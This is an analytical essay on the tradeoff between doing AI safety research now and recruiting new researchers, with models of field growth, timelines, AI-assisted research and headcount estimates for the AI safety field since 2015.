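| 5% a year | 9 months | 56% |
| 10% a year | 2 years | 66% |
| 20% a year | 4.5 years | 82% |
| 40% a year | 9.5 years | 97% |

In the last row, a community plans to work hardest at a date when it is 97% confident it will be too late. The reasoning is valid. Even at 20% growth, capacity saved from 2040 until the middle of 2044 becomes 2.5 times as large, while the later date is two-thirds as likely to be the moment of arrival. If saved capacity grows at that rate, waiting is worth the risk, but most people would sooner conclude that it doesn't grow that fast.

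They would have good reason to, because a field can't keep growing at about 20% a year for decades, as the worked calculation showed. The equation for K also assumes that all growth comes from the community's unused capacity. If newcomers instead arrive because AI is in the news, holding capacity back adds no growth. In the bell-curve example, the peak would then come about six months before 2040 because of the 2% discount, provided that enough people had arrived by then. The commenter's reductio therefore undermines the assumption of high, permanent growth that depends on effort, but not the scheduling method.

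### Why slower growth can mean slower spending

Cook and Corlouer also varied the growth rate of the funder's money in their main model, where the funder spends on research and on influence over AI developers. They tried a constant 5% a year, 10% falling to 5% over about five years, and their best guess of 20% falling to 8.5% over about ten years. With slower growth, the best share of the money to spend was lower, but still higher than the share the community was spending at the time.

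Slower growth can favour slower spending because it leaves the funder poorer over its whole life, so the funder has to make its money last. This can outweigh the lower reward for saving, which favours spending now. Consider a fund that wants to spend the same amount at the end of each year for ten years and finish with nothing. It can spend 24% of its starting money each year if the rest grows by 20%, but only 13% if the rest grows by 5%. Strong diminishing returns within each year push a funder towards this kind of steady spending. The S-shaped curve for the chance of success also favours slower spending by poorer funders. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with little money does best to save until it can reach the steep middle of the curve, while a richer one can head there immediately.

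Which effect is larger depends on how sharply returns diminish. Sempere's draft quotes a standard result for a movement that has only money: optimal spending grows at (r − δ)/η, where η has its second sense, the one in the patience condition. If spending and capital grow at the same rate, the movement spends r − (r − δ)/η of its capital each year. With δ at 2% and η at 2, it spends 3.5% of its capital a year if investments grow by 5%, and 11% if they grow by 20%. With η at 1, it spends 2% in both cases. With η at 0.8, it spends 1.25% at 5% growth, but at 20% growth there is no best rate, because waiting another year is always better.

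Even people who agree that growth depends on effort can draw opposite conclusions from a higher rate. In the bell-curve example, faster growth delayed direct work, while in Cook and Corlouer's main model it sped up spending. In the follow-up, Cook noted that spending early gives up more in the capacity model because saved capacity has a higher return than saved money.

The best guess of 20% also had a weak basis. Cook and Corlouer got it from the growth of all the money committed to effective altruism, from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. The later figure included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month after their report came out, wiping out his fortune. Without that money, growth over the same period was about 7% a year, between their constant 5% and the 10% they called pessimistic.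 A year before, Benjamin Todd had warned in a comment on Sempere and Trammell's summary that FTX's value could easily fall by 90%. A smooth growth rate can't represent the risk of such a sudden loss, even if the average is right.

### Research by outsiders

Cook and Corlouer think the main model's biggest weakness is probably how it treats outside research, especially for anyone with long timelines. In its equations, the stock of research grows only when the funder pays for it, so academics who study the reliability of language models for their own reasons add nothing. The alternate model has the same gap because it leaves out direct work by people outside the community.

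They suggest some partial remedies. One is to let the stock of research grow by itself, but then outsiders' work rises in proportion to the funder's own and soon grows explosively. Another is to raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem first. In the bell-curve example with 20% growth, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% a year moves the peak from 4.5 years after 2040 to 3.25 years after. But this treats outside research as a sudden surprise, when a funder could watch it accumulate and adjust. A more radical alternative would be to assume that the research will happen anyway and the funder only speeds it up, as in Cotton-Barratt's calculation of how far one recruit brings forward a field's growth.

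They say that, as a first approximation, a funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule doesn't matter if there is a lot. The second claim is too strong. On an S-shaped curve, the value of a little more work is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. If outsiders raise the chance of success from 10% to 50%, that product rises from 0.09 to 0.25, which makes the funder's next piece of work almost three times as valuable. If they raise it to 90%, the product is back at 0.09. The funder's work loses most of its value only when success is nearly certain, for example at 99%. A fast-growing outside field could therefore be a reason to spend more at first and less later, and the right time to switch would depend on how hard the problem is.

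What other people do also matters, because each schedule sets a total for the whole community. Cook and Corlouer suppose that a single funder controls all the community's money for AI risk, and Sempere and Trammell plan for a whole movement. The engineer controls only one year of her own time. Even if she accepted that 25% of the field should be doing direct work, she would still have to find out how many people already were. If 80% of her colleagues were running experiments, she should teach her course, but if only 10% were, she should run an experiment.

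## The case that new recruits arrive too late

Someone who takes up AI safety because of the engineer's course won't be ready to do useful research as soon as it ends. They may first need a fellowship of some months or a doctorate of about five years, and they will need longer still before they can mentor anyone else. If transformative AI is only a few years away, the field's growth has no time to compound, and anyone who can do research should do it now.

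This argument has become more pressing as forecasts have shortened. According to Ord, the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ord sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. One such plea came from the commenter on Bergal's essay who thought half of new entrants might never catch up with AI systems. Forethought accepts part of the argument, judging outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

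### Counting the doublings

The table shows how many times a field could double before a deadline, counting from when someone who starts training now would finish. The training times, six months for a fellowship and five years for a doctorate, are round figures.

| Growth rate and training | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% a year, no training | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 21% a year, six-month fellowship | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
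| 21% a year, five-year doctorate | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 40% a year, no training | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 40% a year, six-month fellowship | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40% a year, five-year doctorate | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

A field growing 21% a year takes more than three years to double. A doctorate started today would take up all of a five-year deadline.

Even these figures favor recruiting too much, because they assume newcomers can bring in others as soon as their training ends. If a recruit takes a six-month fellowship and can start bringing in and training others only three years after joining, and existing members bring in all newcomers, each established researcher must bring in 0.34 people a year to keep the field growing at 21%, instead of 0.19. For 40% growth, each would have to bring in 0.92 people a year, which is a lot for someone who also does research.

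The next table applies these delays to the worked calculation, with growth at 21% and η at 0.3. The values are in present research-years.

| Recruit's training | Source of growth | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Independent of effort | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| None | Depends on effort | 3.3 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Six-month fellowship | Independent of effort | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
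| Six-month fellowship | Depends on effort | 2.0 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Five-year doctorate | Either | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

Without delays, the cause of the field's growth makes a large difference to what a recruit is worth over five years (5.8 against 3.6). Delays remove almost all of that difference, because the recruit's own recruits have barely started by then. So two people who both expect AI within five years should agree about what a recruit is worth, even if they disagree about why the field is growing.

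The zeros slightly undervalue doctoral students, who do some research before they graduate. If their work counts for a tenth of a scientist's, as in the CAIS models, three years of it are worth 0.25 of a present research-year and five years are worth 0.36, both well short of a year of the engineer's own research.

The year she spends on the course also reduces the time her recruit has for research. If the course takes the full year and he then does a six-month fellowship, he has only a year and a half left before a three-year deadline, and his work is worth 1.1 research-years. The course would have to produce 0.9 such recruits to match her experiment, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the earlier calculation, which assumed that recruits start at once. Few people running a one-year course could be confident of producing that many.

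The delays also weaken Cook and Corlouer's advice that a movement expecting AGI around 2030 should use up only 5% to 10% of its capacity a year. That advice assumed that unspent capacity would grow by 40% a year from the start.

### Urgent work first, recruiting later

One way to handle uncertainty about the deadline is to do the urgent research first and turn to recruiting only if the next few years pass without transformative AI.

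This argument is sound if newcomers will arrive whatever anyone does, because a pause in recruiting then has little effect on the field's size. But if growth comes from existing members bringing in others, a field that would have grown by 21% a year but stands still for three years is 44% smaller at every later date than it would have been, at least until it nears its ceiling. At 40% growth, it is 64% smaller. Forethought makes the same point more generally, that some work that helps on long timelines can't be postponed without loss. But it also notes that research aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI comes later, so a field that stopped running courses wouldn't stop growing altogether.

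### When AI systems do the research

A recruit can also arrive too late because AI systems have learned to do the job in the meantime. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finish research work without help. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

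Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Claude had some part in more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

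If safety researchers have help like this, headcount growth no longer measures how much more the field can do. If the field adds 21% more people in a year and everyone in it gets through twice as much work, it has 2.4 times as much labour as before, but its results will grow by less. According to a guess in Redwood Research's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress as a whole to double, which corresponds to a returns exponent of about 0.43 in the worked calculation.

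The effect on a recruit's value depends on whether AI systems replace people or work under them. Suppose AI raises the field's total labour fivefold and η stays at 0.3. If the AI systems do the same work as people, a recruit adds one person's labour to a pool five times as large, and a year of that person's work is worth 0.32 times what it would have been without AI (5^−0.7). If people instead direct AI systems and each get five times as much done, a recruit also adds five times as much labour, and the same year is worth 1.6 times what it would have been (5^0.3).

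The gap widens if improving AI systems replace people. If total labour then doubles every year, a research-year loses 38% of its value for each year of delay. Even if human research continues forever, a recruit is then worth 1.6 present research-years after a six-month fellowship and 0.18 after a doctorate, so the too-late argument doesn't depend on a deadline. If people instead direct AI systems, each person's output of labour doubles every year, and headcount grows by 21% a year on its own, a research-year gains almost 8% in value each year. A recruit who needs training then loses only the time it takes.

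The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about AI agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models. The agents' skills are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they still failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. This suggests a growing need for people who can choose problems and check results.

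But that need may not last. The same researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more direct test. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% five months later. Choosing the next step is a large part of directing research, so a recruit who trains for five years to direct AI systems may find that the systems no longer need direction.

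OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that means six people with agents are about as useful as ten without, agents may be making some people more productive and others dispensable. Agents succeed most often at short, clearly specified tasks, the kind a mentor might give to a new fellow. AI could therefore make experienced researchers more valuable and beginners less so, while also removing the work that beginners used to learn from.

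Directing AI systems is expensive too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A newcomer at a small non-profit is unlikely to have that budget, so the figures from AI companies probably overstate how much agents would add to a typical recruit's work. Funders might prefer to buy the AI labour directly. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can have as many equally skilled AI workers as it can pay for, without searching for them. A funder who expects this has a reason to save money instead of training people, provided the AI systems arrive before the critical period is over.

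AI labour also does not go to safety by default. Soni reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. When work advanced safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work, so the true shares may be higher. But most of the extra research labour is still making AI more powerful, which brings the deadline closer. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. If the whole field sped up that much, ten years of progress would take a little over five.

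### Ord's case for broad timelines

Everything so far treats the deadline as known, which Ord thinks is the mistake. *Broad Timelines* argues that people should spread their probability over many years rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, often because they come from different fields and know different things, and it would be arrogant to give almost no weight to the ones you disagree with. Most of these experts are also unsure.

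Ord's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculates that this forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A student who finishes a doctorate as the next term ends, in January 2033, therefore has a 37% chance of graduating before such AI arrives. Ord's own forecast gives a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a student who started a doctorate today would have about an 80% chance of finishing before it arrives.

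Graduating before transformative AI arrives isn't enough, since a student who finishes six months before it has only six months to be useful. But given these probabilities, even someone with Kokotajlo's views can't treat a five-year project as worthless. Ord thinks people underrate slow projects, including doctorates, and cites his own experience. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and people who work on these risks now tell him that it inspired them. This is weak evidence, because nobody would be telling him that if AGI had come quickly.

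Ord still wants society to hedge against AI arriving early by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments do far too little of this, even if people in AI safety already do enough.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2026, he granted that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected the advice that everybody should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He preferred that people specialise, with some preparing for early AI and others for late AI, so that the community covers the whole range. On this view, the engineer has to ask which part of the range has too few people working on it and whether she would be better at filling that gap by research or by teaching, which she can do without settling the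 date.

Ord's account of what a longer wait would bring also supports recruiting. He expects that by 2035 the leading companies and the core technology of AI may be different, and public opinion about regulation may have shifted a great deal. Such changes would strengthen his earlier point about nearsightedness, which favours recruits who can switch questions over experiments on today's models.

Whether the engineer should give up her course depends on how likely she thinks short timelines are. Suppose the deadline is either three or ten years away, and newcomers would arrive anyway. Her course takes a year and has an even chance of producing one counterfactual recruit, who then needs a six-month fellowship. The course is worth 0.56 research-years if the deadline is three years away and 2.1 if it is ten, while her experiment is worth one in either case. She should run the course unless she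 puts the chance of the three-year deadline above 71%. If a research-year does three times as much good when the deadline is close, perhaps because so few other people can help in time, that threshold drops to 45%.

### How much more early work matters

Forethought calls this last quantity leverage, meaning how much good a given strategy does if AI research becomes fully automated by a particular date. It grants that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But it adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and that this likelihood also depends on the date.

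To estimate the size of this effect, two contributors, Mia and Will, guessed the chances that a world that had avoided a takeover would also avoid four other failures: extreme concentration of power, some other catastrophe, power in the hands of people with bad values, and a failure to reflect well or to reach fair bargains between different values. The product of Mia's guesses is 0.21 if automation comes by the end of 2027 and 0.27 if it comes by the end of 2035. The product of Will's is 0.044 and 0.068. Will's estimates are much lower, but both imply that preventing a takeover is worth more on the later timeline, by 29% for Mia and 54% for Will. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

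Forethought thinks it plausible that some experienced researchers can meet that threshold, partly because people in AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies. Those people would probably lose influence if governments took over AI projects or if China moved ahead, and Forethought expects both to become more likely with time. The numbers are weak evidence, however, because Mia and Will say that on another day they could easily have rated the future with the shortest timeline as the most valuable.

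For recruiting, the difference between the dates is much larger than 50%. In the worked calculation, a recruit who begins a six-month fellowship at the start of 2027 does 0.45 research-years of work by the end of that year and 4.8 by the end of 2035, more than ten times as much. Nearly all the value of recruiting therefore comes from the later dates, so it falls roughly in proportion to the probability moved away from them. Moving 30% of the probability from 2035 to 2027 makes a recruit about 27% less valuable. That can tip a close decision towards research, but it can't justify abandoning recruitment unless the early date is close to certain or early research matters many times more than later research.

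Forethought distinguishes work to prevent AI takeover from work to improve the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It expects the second kind to do the most good if AI research is automated ten or more years from now, so its recruits have more time to train.

### Recruits who need little training

These calculations assume the delays typical of students. An experienced security engineer or machine-learning researcher who could contribute after three months would be worth 2.2 research-years before a three-year deadline, compared with 2.5 for someone who needed no training. With a five-year deadline, the same recruit would be worth 3.4. In the CAIS models, workshops for professionals also came out far ahead of programmes for students. Managers and operations staff may need even less time, since much of their knowledge carries over from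 other fields.

Three months may be optimistic for research. Even technically skilled newcomers have to learn which safety problems matter and what others have already tried, usually from a researcher who gives up time to teach them. Forethought's advice to concentrate on early dates was for people who already have that knowledge. However, professionals who have spent years setting tasks for junior colleagues and checking the results already have some of the skills needed to direct AI systems. If AI does replace beginners first, these professionals are the recruits it is least likely to replace soon.

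The case that recruits arrive too late is therefore much stronger against a programme for undergraduates than against one for mid-career professionals. If the engineer expects transformative AI in about three years and still wants to recruit, she could replace her year-long course for graduate students with a weekend workshop for her former colleagues. A colleague who changed jobs because of the workshop and was doing good safety research three months later would contribute more before transformative AI arrived than she would in two years of her own work.

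## How fast the field has grown since 2015

Most of the calculations above assume that the field grows by 21% a year. Measurements of its growth since 2015 range from under 20% a year to more than 100%. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about who belongs to the field, and much of the rest comes from how people have estimated the size of the field in years when nobody counted.

### Staff at safety organisations

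Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the field twice. In 2022 he listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many people at each worked full time on safety, which gave about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* he used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. His new totals were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

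Technical work grew from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year. Over the same period, the whole field grew from 400 to 1,100, or 40% a year, and non-technical work grew by 71% a year.

McAleese's own growth rates are mostly lower. He fitted curves to the years 2010 to 2025 and got 24% a year for the number of technical organisations and 21% for technical FTEs. He got about 30% for non-technical organisations and FTEs, but he used a straight line, which adds the same amount every year. Its percentage growth therefore keeps falling, so the 30% must be some kind of average.

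The technical curve gives 21% instead of 26% partly because it starts in 2010, when the field was hardly growing. The figure also depends on how McAleese estimated past headcounts. He had only present ones, so he assumed that each organisation had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025. Google DeepMind started in 2010 and has 30 technical safety researchers on his list, so he counts 30 there in 2010 as well. That can't be right, because according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were still doing almost all AI safety work in 2014.

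Adding up McAleese's list by founding date and fitting an exponential curve from 2010 reproduces his 21% growth rate. Starting the fit in 2015 gives 27%.

In his 2022 model, McAleese assumed that each organisation started from almost nothing and grew steadily to its present size. The next table applies both assumptions to his 2025 lists. In the steady-growth columns, every organisation starts at one person.

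| Year | Technical FTEs, constant staff | Technical FTEs, steady growth | All FTEs, constant staff | All FTEs, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | 105 | 38 |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | 224 | 71 |
| 2019 | 134 | 65 | 346 | 130 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 680 | 316 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 1,093 | 1,093 |
| Yearly growth, 2015–2025 | 27% | 37% | 26% | 40% |
| Yearly growth, 2022–2025 | 16% | 56% | 17% | 51% |

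Real organisations often grow quickly for a few years and then level off, so the truth is probably between the two. McAleese's estimates at the time, 300 technical FTEs and 400 in total, fall between the two versions of the 2022 figures, so growth rates of 26% and 40% look reasonable for the last three years, though neither is precise.

The constant-staff method also understates recent growth. When a reader thought the technical curve was levelling off in 2025, McAleese replied that he had counted only up to September. But the curve would have looked flat anyway, because organisations that started in 2025 added 24 FTEs, the closure of three others removed 25, and the method counts anyone an older organisation hired that year in all its earlier years too.

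### How small the field was at the start

The growth rate since 2015 depends heavily on whether the field had about 40 people or about 100 that year. McAleese estimated that about 50 people were working on technical AI safety in 2015. A reader who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own estimate was too high.

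Spending provides an independent check on the headcount estimates. AI Impacts estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, roughly doubling each year. The constant-staff method implies 192 people in 2016, or about $34,000 per person, including rent and other overheads. Steady growth implies 52 people and about $127,000 per person, which is much more plausible. Growth since 2015 was therefore probably closer to 40% a year than to 26%.

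The same review found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, while McAleese's lists contain only 18 entries that go back that far. The missing programmes must have been small, since $6.6 million shared among 50 organisations comes to about $130,000 each. But if McAleese left out many people who worked in short-lived early programmes, the field started out larger and has grown more slowly than the steady-growth columns suggest.

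Other early figures are rougher. In an undated early profile of the problem, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours gives a "few dozen" full-time workers for 2017. Reaching over a thousand in 2025 from that base would require growth of about 54% a year, which is higher than either method gives for the same period (22% with constant staff and 41% with steady growth).

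The 54% annual growth rate probably comes from comparing a narrow count in 2017 with a broader one in 2025. 80,000 Hours takes its 2017 figure from its co-founder Benjamin Todd and its 2025 figure from McAleese, who includes policy staff, campaigners and government officials. In 2022 Todd counted about 100 researchers in some ten safety groups, up from about 30 in 2017, which is growth of 27% a year, half the 54% rate.

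### People who appear in one count and not the other

The same problem affects McAleese's two estimates, especially for non-technical work. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on his 2025 list, but in 2022 he counted only about 100 in total. Either these organisations nearly tripled their safety staff in three years, or he counted more generously the second time.

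At least one organisation's apparent growth comes mostly from how its staff were counted. McAleese put the non-technical staff of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at four or five in 2022 and at 25 in 2025. If only a quarter of the 25 work on the governance of very advanced AI, as a researcher there estimated, the true figure is about six. The largest new organisation, the European AI Office, opened in 2024 and accounts for 50 FTEs, a tenth of the non-technical total. Someone interested only in catastrophic risk might count far fewer of its officials and so find slower growth.

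One change in how technical researchers were counted, however, makes growth look slower. The 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, mainly independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 list has no such category, though it includes a few individuals and MATS, the mentoring fellowship. Without those 80, McAleese's 2022 count is about 220, and growth to 604 is 40% a year instead of 26%. Some of the rise from 220 to 604, though, comes from organisations he missed in 2022.

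McAleese's 2022 model had technical research growing by 28% a year and predicted 484 FTEs for 2025. His 2025 count was 604, a quarter above the forecast, after he corrected an initial total of 620 that included Apart Research twice. This is some support for growth of 28% or more, but it isn't a clean test, because the forecast was based on a shorter list of organizations than the count.

Another reader pointed out that McAleese consistently revises his counts for past years upward. His estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in 2022 to more than 100 in 2025. The reader reasoned that if McAleese always discovers people several years late, today's count may be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had listed more organisations and had also switched from assuming that staff numbers grew steadily to assuming that they stayed constant. The switch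 alone accounts for much of the revision. For 2016, the 2025 list gives 108 technical FTEs assuming constant staff and 34 assuming steady growth.

Several researchers told McAleese that he had missed people. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on his list. This researcher also said that many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups, even some with "AI safety" in their names. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A third asked why he had included DeepMind but not other leading companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. His published lists do include Anthropic's technical staff and OpenAI, but not xAI. McAleese accepted that he was counting people at AI safety organisations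 as a proxy for the field.

Leaving people out of the count affects the estimated growth rate only if the share left out changes. If McAleese had missed half the field in both years, he would still have estimated growth of 26%. The academics matter because their numbers may have grown faster than the staff of safety organisations.

A separate estimate for 2022 shows how wide the margin of error is. It combined three methods, which gave averages of 196, 267 and 580 people for technical research alone. The highest came from the method that also counted a share of ordinary academic computer science. The combined estimate for the whole field was 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. If 1,100 is right for 2025, that interval implies growth of between 3% and 77% a year since 2022.

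### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Conference papers include work by the academics whom McAleese's lists leave out. The next table shows the number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 using their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers | Growth on the year before |
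|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 189% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 110% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 266% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 101% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The number of safety papers grew by 110% a year up to 2024 and by 109% a year up to 2025. Even before NeurIPS, the other two conferences had accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did in 2025. Part of this growth reflects the expansion of the conferences themselves, but safety's share of accepted papers also rose, by 62% a year between 2019 and 2025.

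Most of the new papers come from people outside the safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts had one. Papers with such a link increased 30-fold in seven years, and papers without one increased about 200-fold. The starting numbers are tiny and the search missed some links, but the difference is too large for these problems to explain. The critics who said that McAleese overlooks academics were right, and that part of the field has been growing faster than the part he counts.

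In AI safety, the broad count grows faster than the narrow one because many researchers in established machine-learning departments have taken up the subject. Erdil and colleagues warned about the opposite pattern.

They may not all have joined the field. The largest category is interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Companies need much of this work to make ordinary products behave well, and nobody has rated the papers for their relevance to catastrophic risk. A language model has to separate safety from neighbouring subjects such as truthfulness and fairness, and the boundary is unclear. The count also omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where safety organisations publish much of their research.

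Other counts also show fast growth. New preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, growth of at least 82% a year. McAleese found 45 researchers with an "AI governance" tag on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and over 300 three years later, growth of at least 88% a year. People choose these tags themselves, so some of the 300 may have already been doing this work under a different label.

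Growth in paper counts across the whole subject is a poor measure of crowding around the engineer's experiment on deceptive behaviour, because few of those papers compete with it. In eight years, the three conferences accepted only 34 papers on scheming and deception and 9 on control, which covers ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it has bad goals. If she used the 109% growth in paper counts anyway, she would conclude that she had to hurry, because a research-year would lose about 40% of its value for each year of delay, instead of 12.5%.

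### Figures for 2026

Most of the 2026 figures are higher than McAleese's because they include more kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says his count of 1,100 is probably too low and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI. Todd is pretty confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment alone. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, but they are still unpublished.

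These numbers can't be used to extend the series from 2025. Nearly all of the apparent 173% growth, from 1,100 to 3,000 in a year, would come from newly counting people who were already in the field.

Counts of safety staff at AI companies have the same difficulty. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports that she counted roughly 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's lists have 105 FTEs at the same companies, with none at xAI. The biggest gap is at OpenAI, where she found about 200 and he had 25, a difference that six months of hiring can't explain. According to the commentary, she didn't define "safety", and a company's safety staff can include people who moderate content or write policy as well as alignment researchers.

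Enrolment in training programmes gives some indication of future headcount. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate of 2,000 research fellows for 2026, nearly twice McAleese's count of the whole field. If only a quarter of them took safety jobs, they would add 500 people, or 45% of his total, before subtracting departures. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and others probably place a smaller share. Some people also complete several fellowships or already have safety jobs. Even so, unless most fellows fail to find work in the field, its headcount must be growing faster than 21% a year.

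### Growth in capabilities research

A safety field that grows by 26% a year can still shrink relative to capabilities research. 80,000 Hours believes that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 some four years later, or 78% a year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff. Many of those employees sell or run products, so these figures overstate the growth of research. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, based partly on the output of machine-learning papers, which was doubling every two years.

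If capabilities research grows by 35% a year and technical safety research by 26%, the number of capabilities researchers for each technical safety researcher doubles in ten years. If technical safety grows by 21% a year, that ratio doubles in a little over six years. If we count all safety work, not only technical work, and it has grown by 40% a year, safety is slowly catching up.

Safety research is catching up quickly when measured by conference papers. The number of papers on other topics grew by 27% a year between 2019 and 2025, a quarter of the rate for safety papers. However, companies leave much of their capabilities research unpublished, so conference papers probably understate how fast capabilities research is growing.

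Safety would remain the smaller field for a long time in any of these cases because it starts out so much smaller. In 2022 Todd estimated that there were more than 100,000 capabilities researchers, a thousand times his count of technical safety researchers. McAleese thought this figure was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art, but he still expected that narrower count to exceed the number of people working on safety.

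### The assumed rates against the record

The next table compares four earlier assumptions with the growth of technical staff, all staff and conference papers. The staff ranges span McAleese's fitted rate, the change between his two estimates, and the two reconstructions from 2015. They exclude the 16% to 56% range for 2022 to 2025 because it depends almost entirely on the method.

| Assumption | Technical staff: 21–37% a year | All staff: 26–40% a year | Conference papers: 109% a year |
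|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: double-digit growth | Supported | Supported | Far too low |
| McAleese in 2022: 28% a year for technical researchers | Supported | Supported, near the low end | Far too low |
| Cook and Corlouer: 40% a year, falling towards 20% | Starting rate a little too high | Starting rate supported, at the top of the range | Far too low |
| Center for AI Safety: a one-year head start makes a subfield 20% larger | Possible if the head start brings growth forward by 7 to 11 months | Possible if it brings growth forward by 6.5 to 9.5 months | Possible if it brings growth forward by 3 months |

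Ord's growth assumption is the safest. His estimate that one early hour could lead to a hundred later ones required growth of only 14% to 20% a year, and every plausible reading of the staff counts since 2015 gives a higher rate. However, he was writing about everyone who works on existential risk, and AI safety may well have grown faster than the rest of that field.

McAleese's 28% growth estimate has also held up well for the group it covers. The 21% used in most of the calculations above is at the bottom of the range because it includes the years of slow growth before 2015 and is calculated as if DeepMind had a full safety team from its first day.

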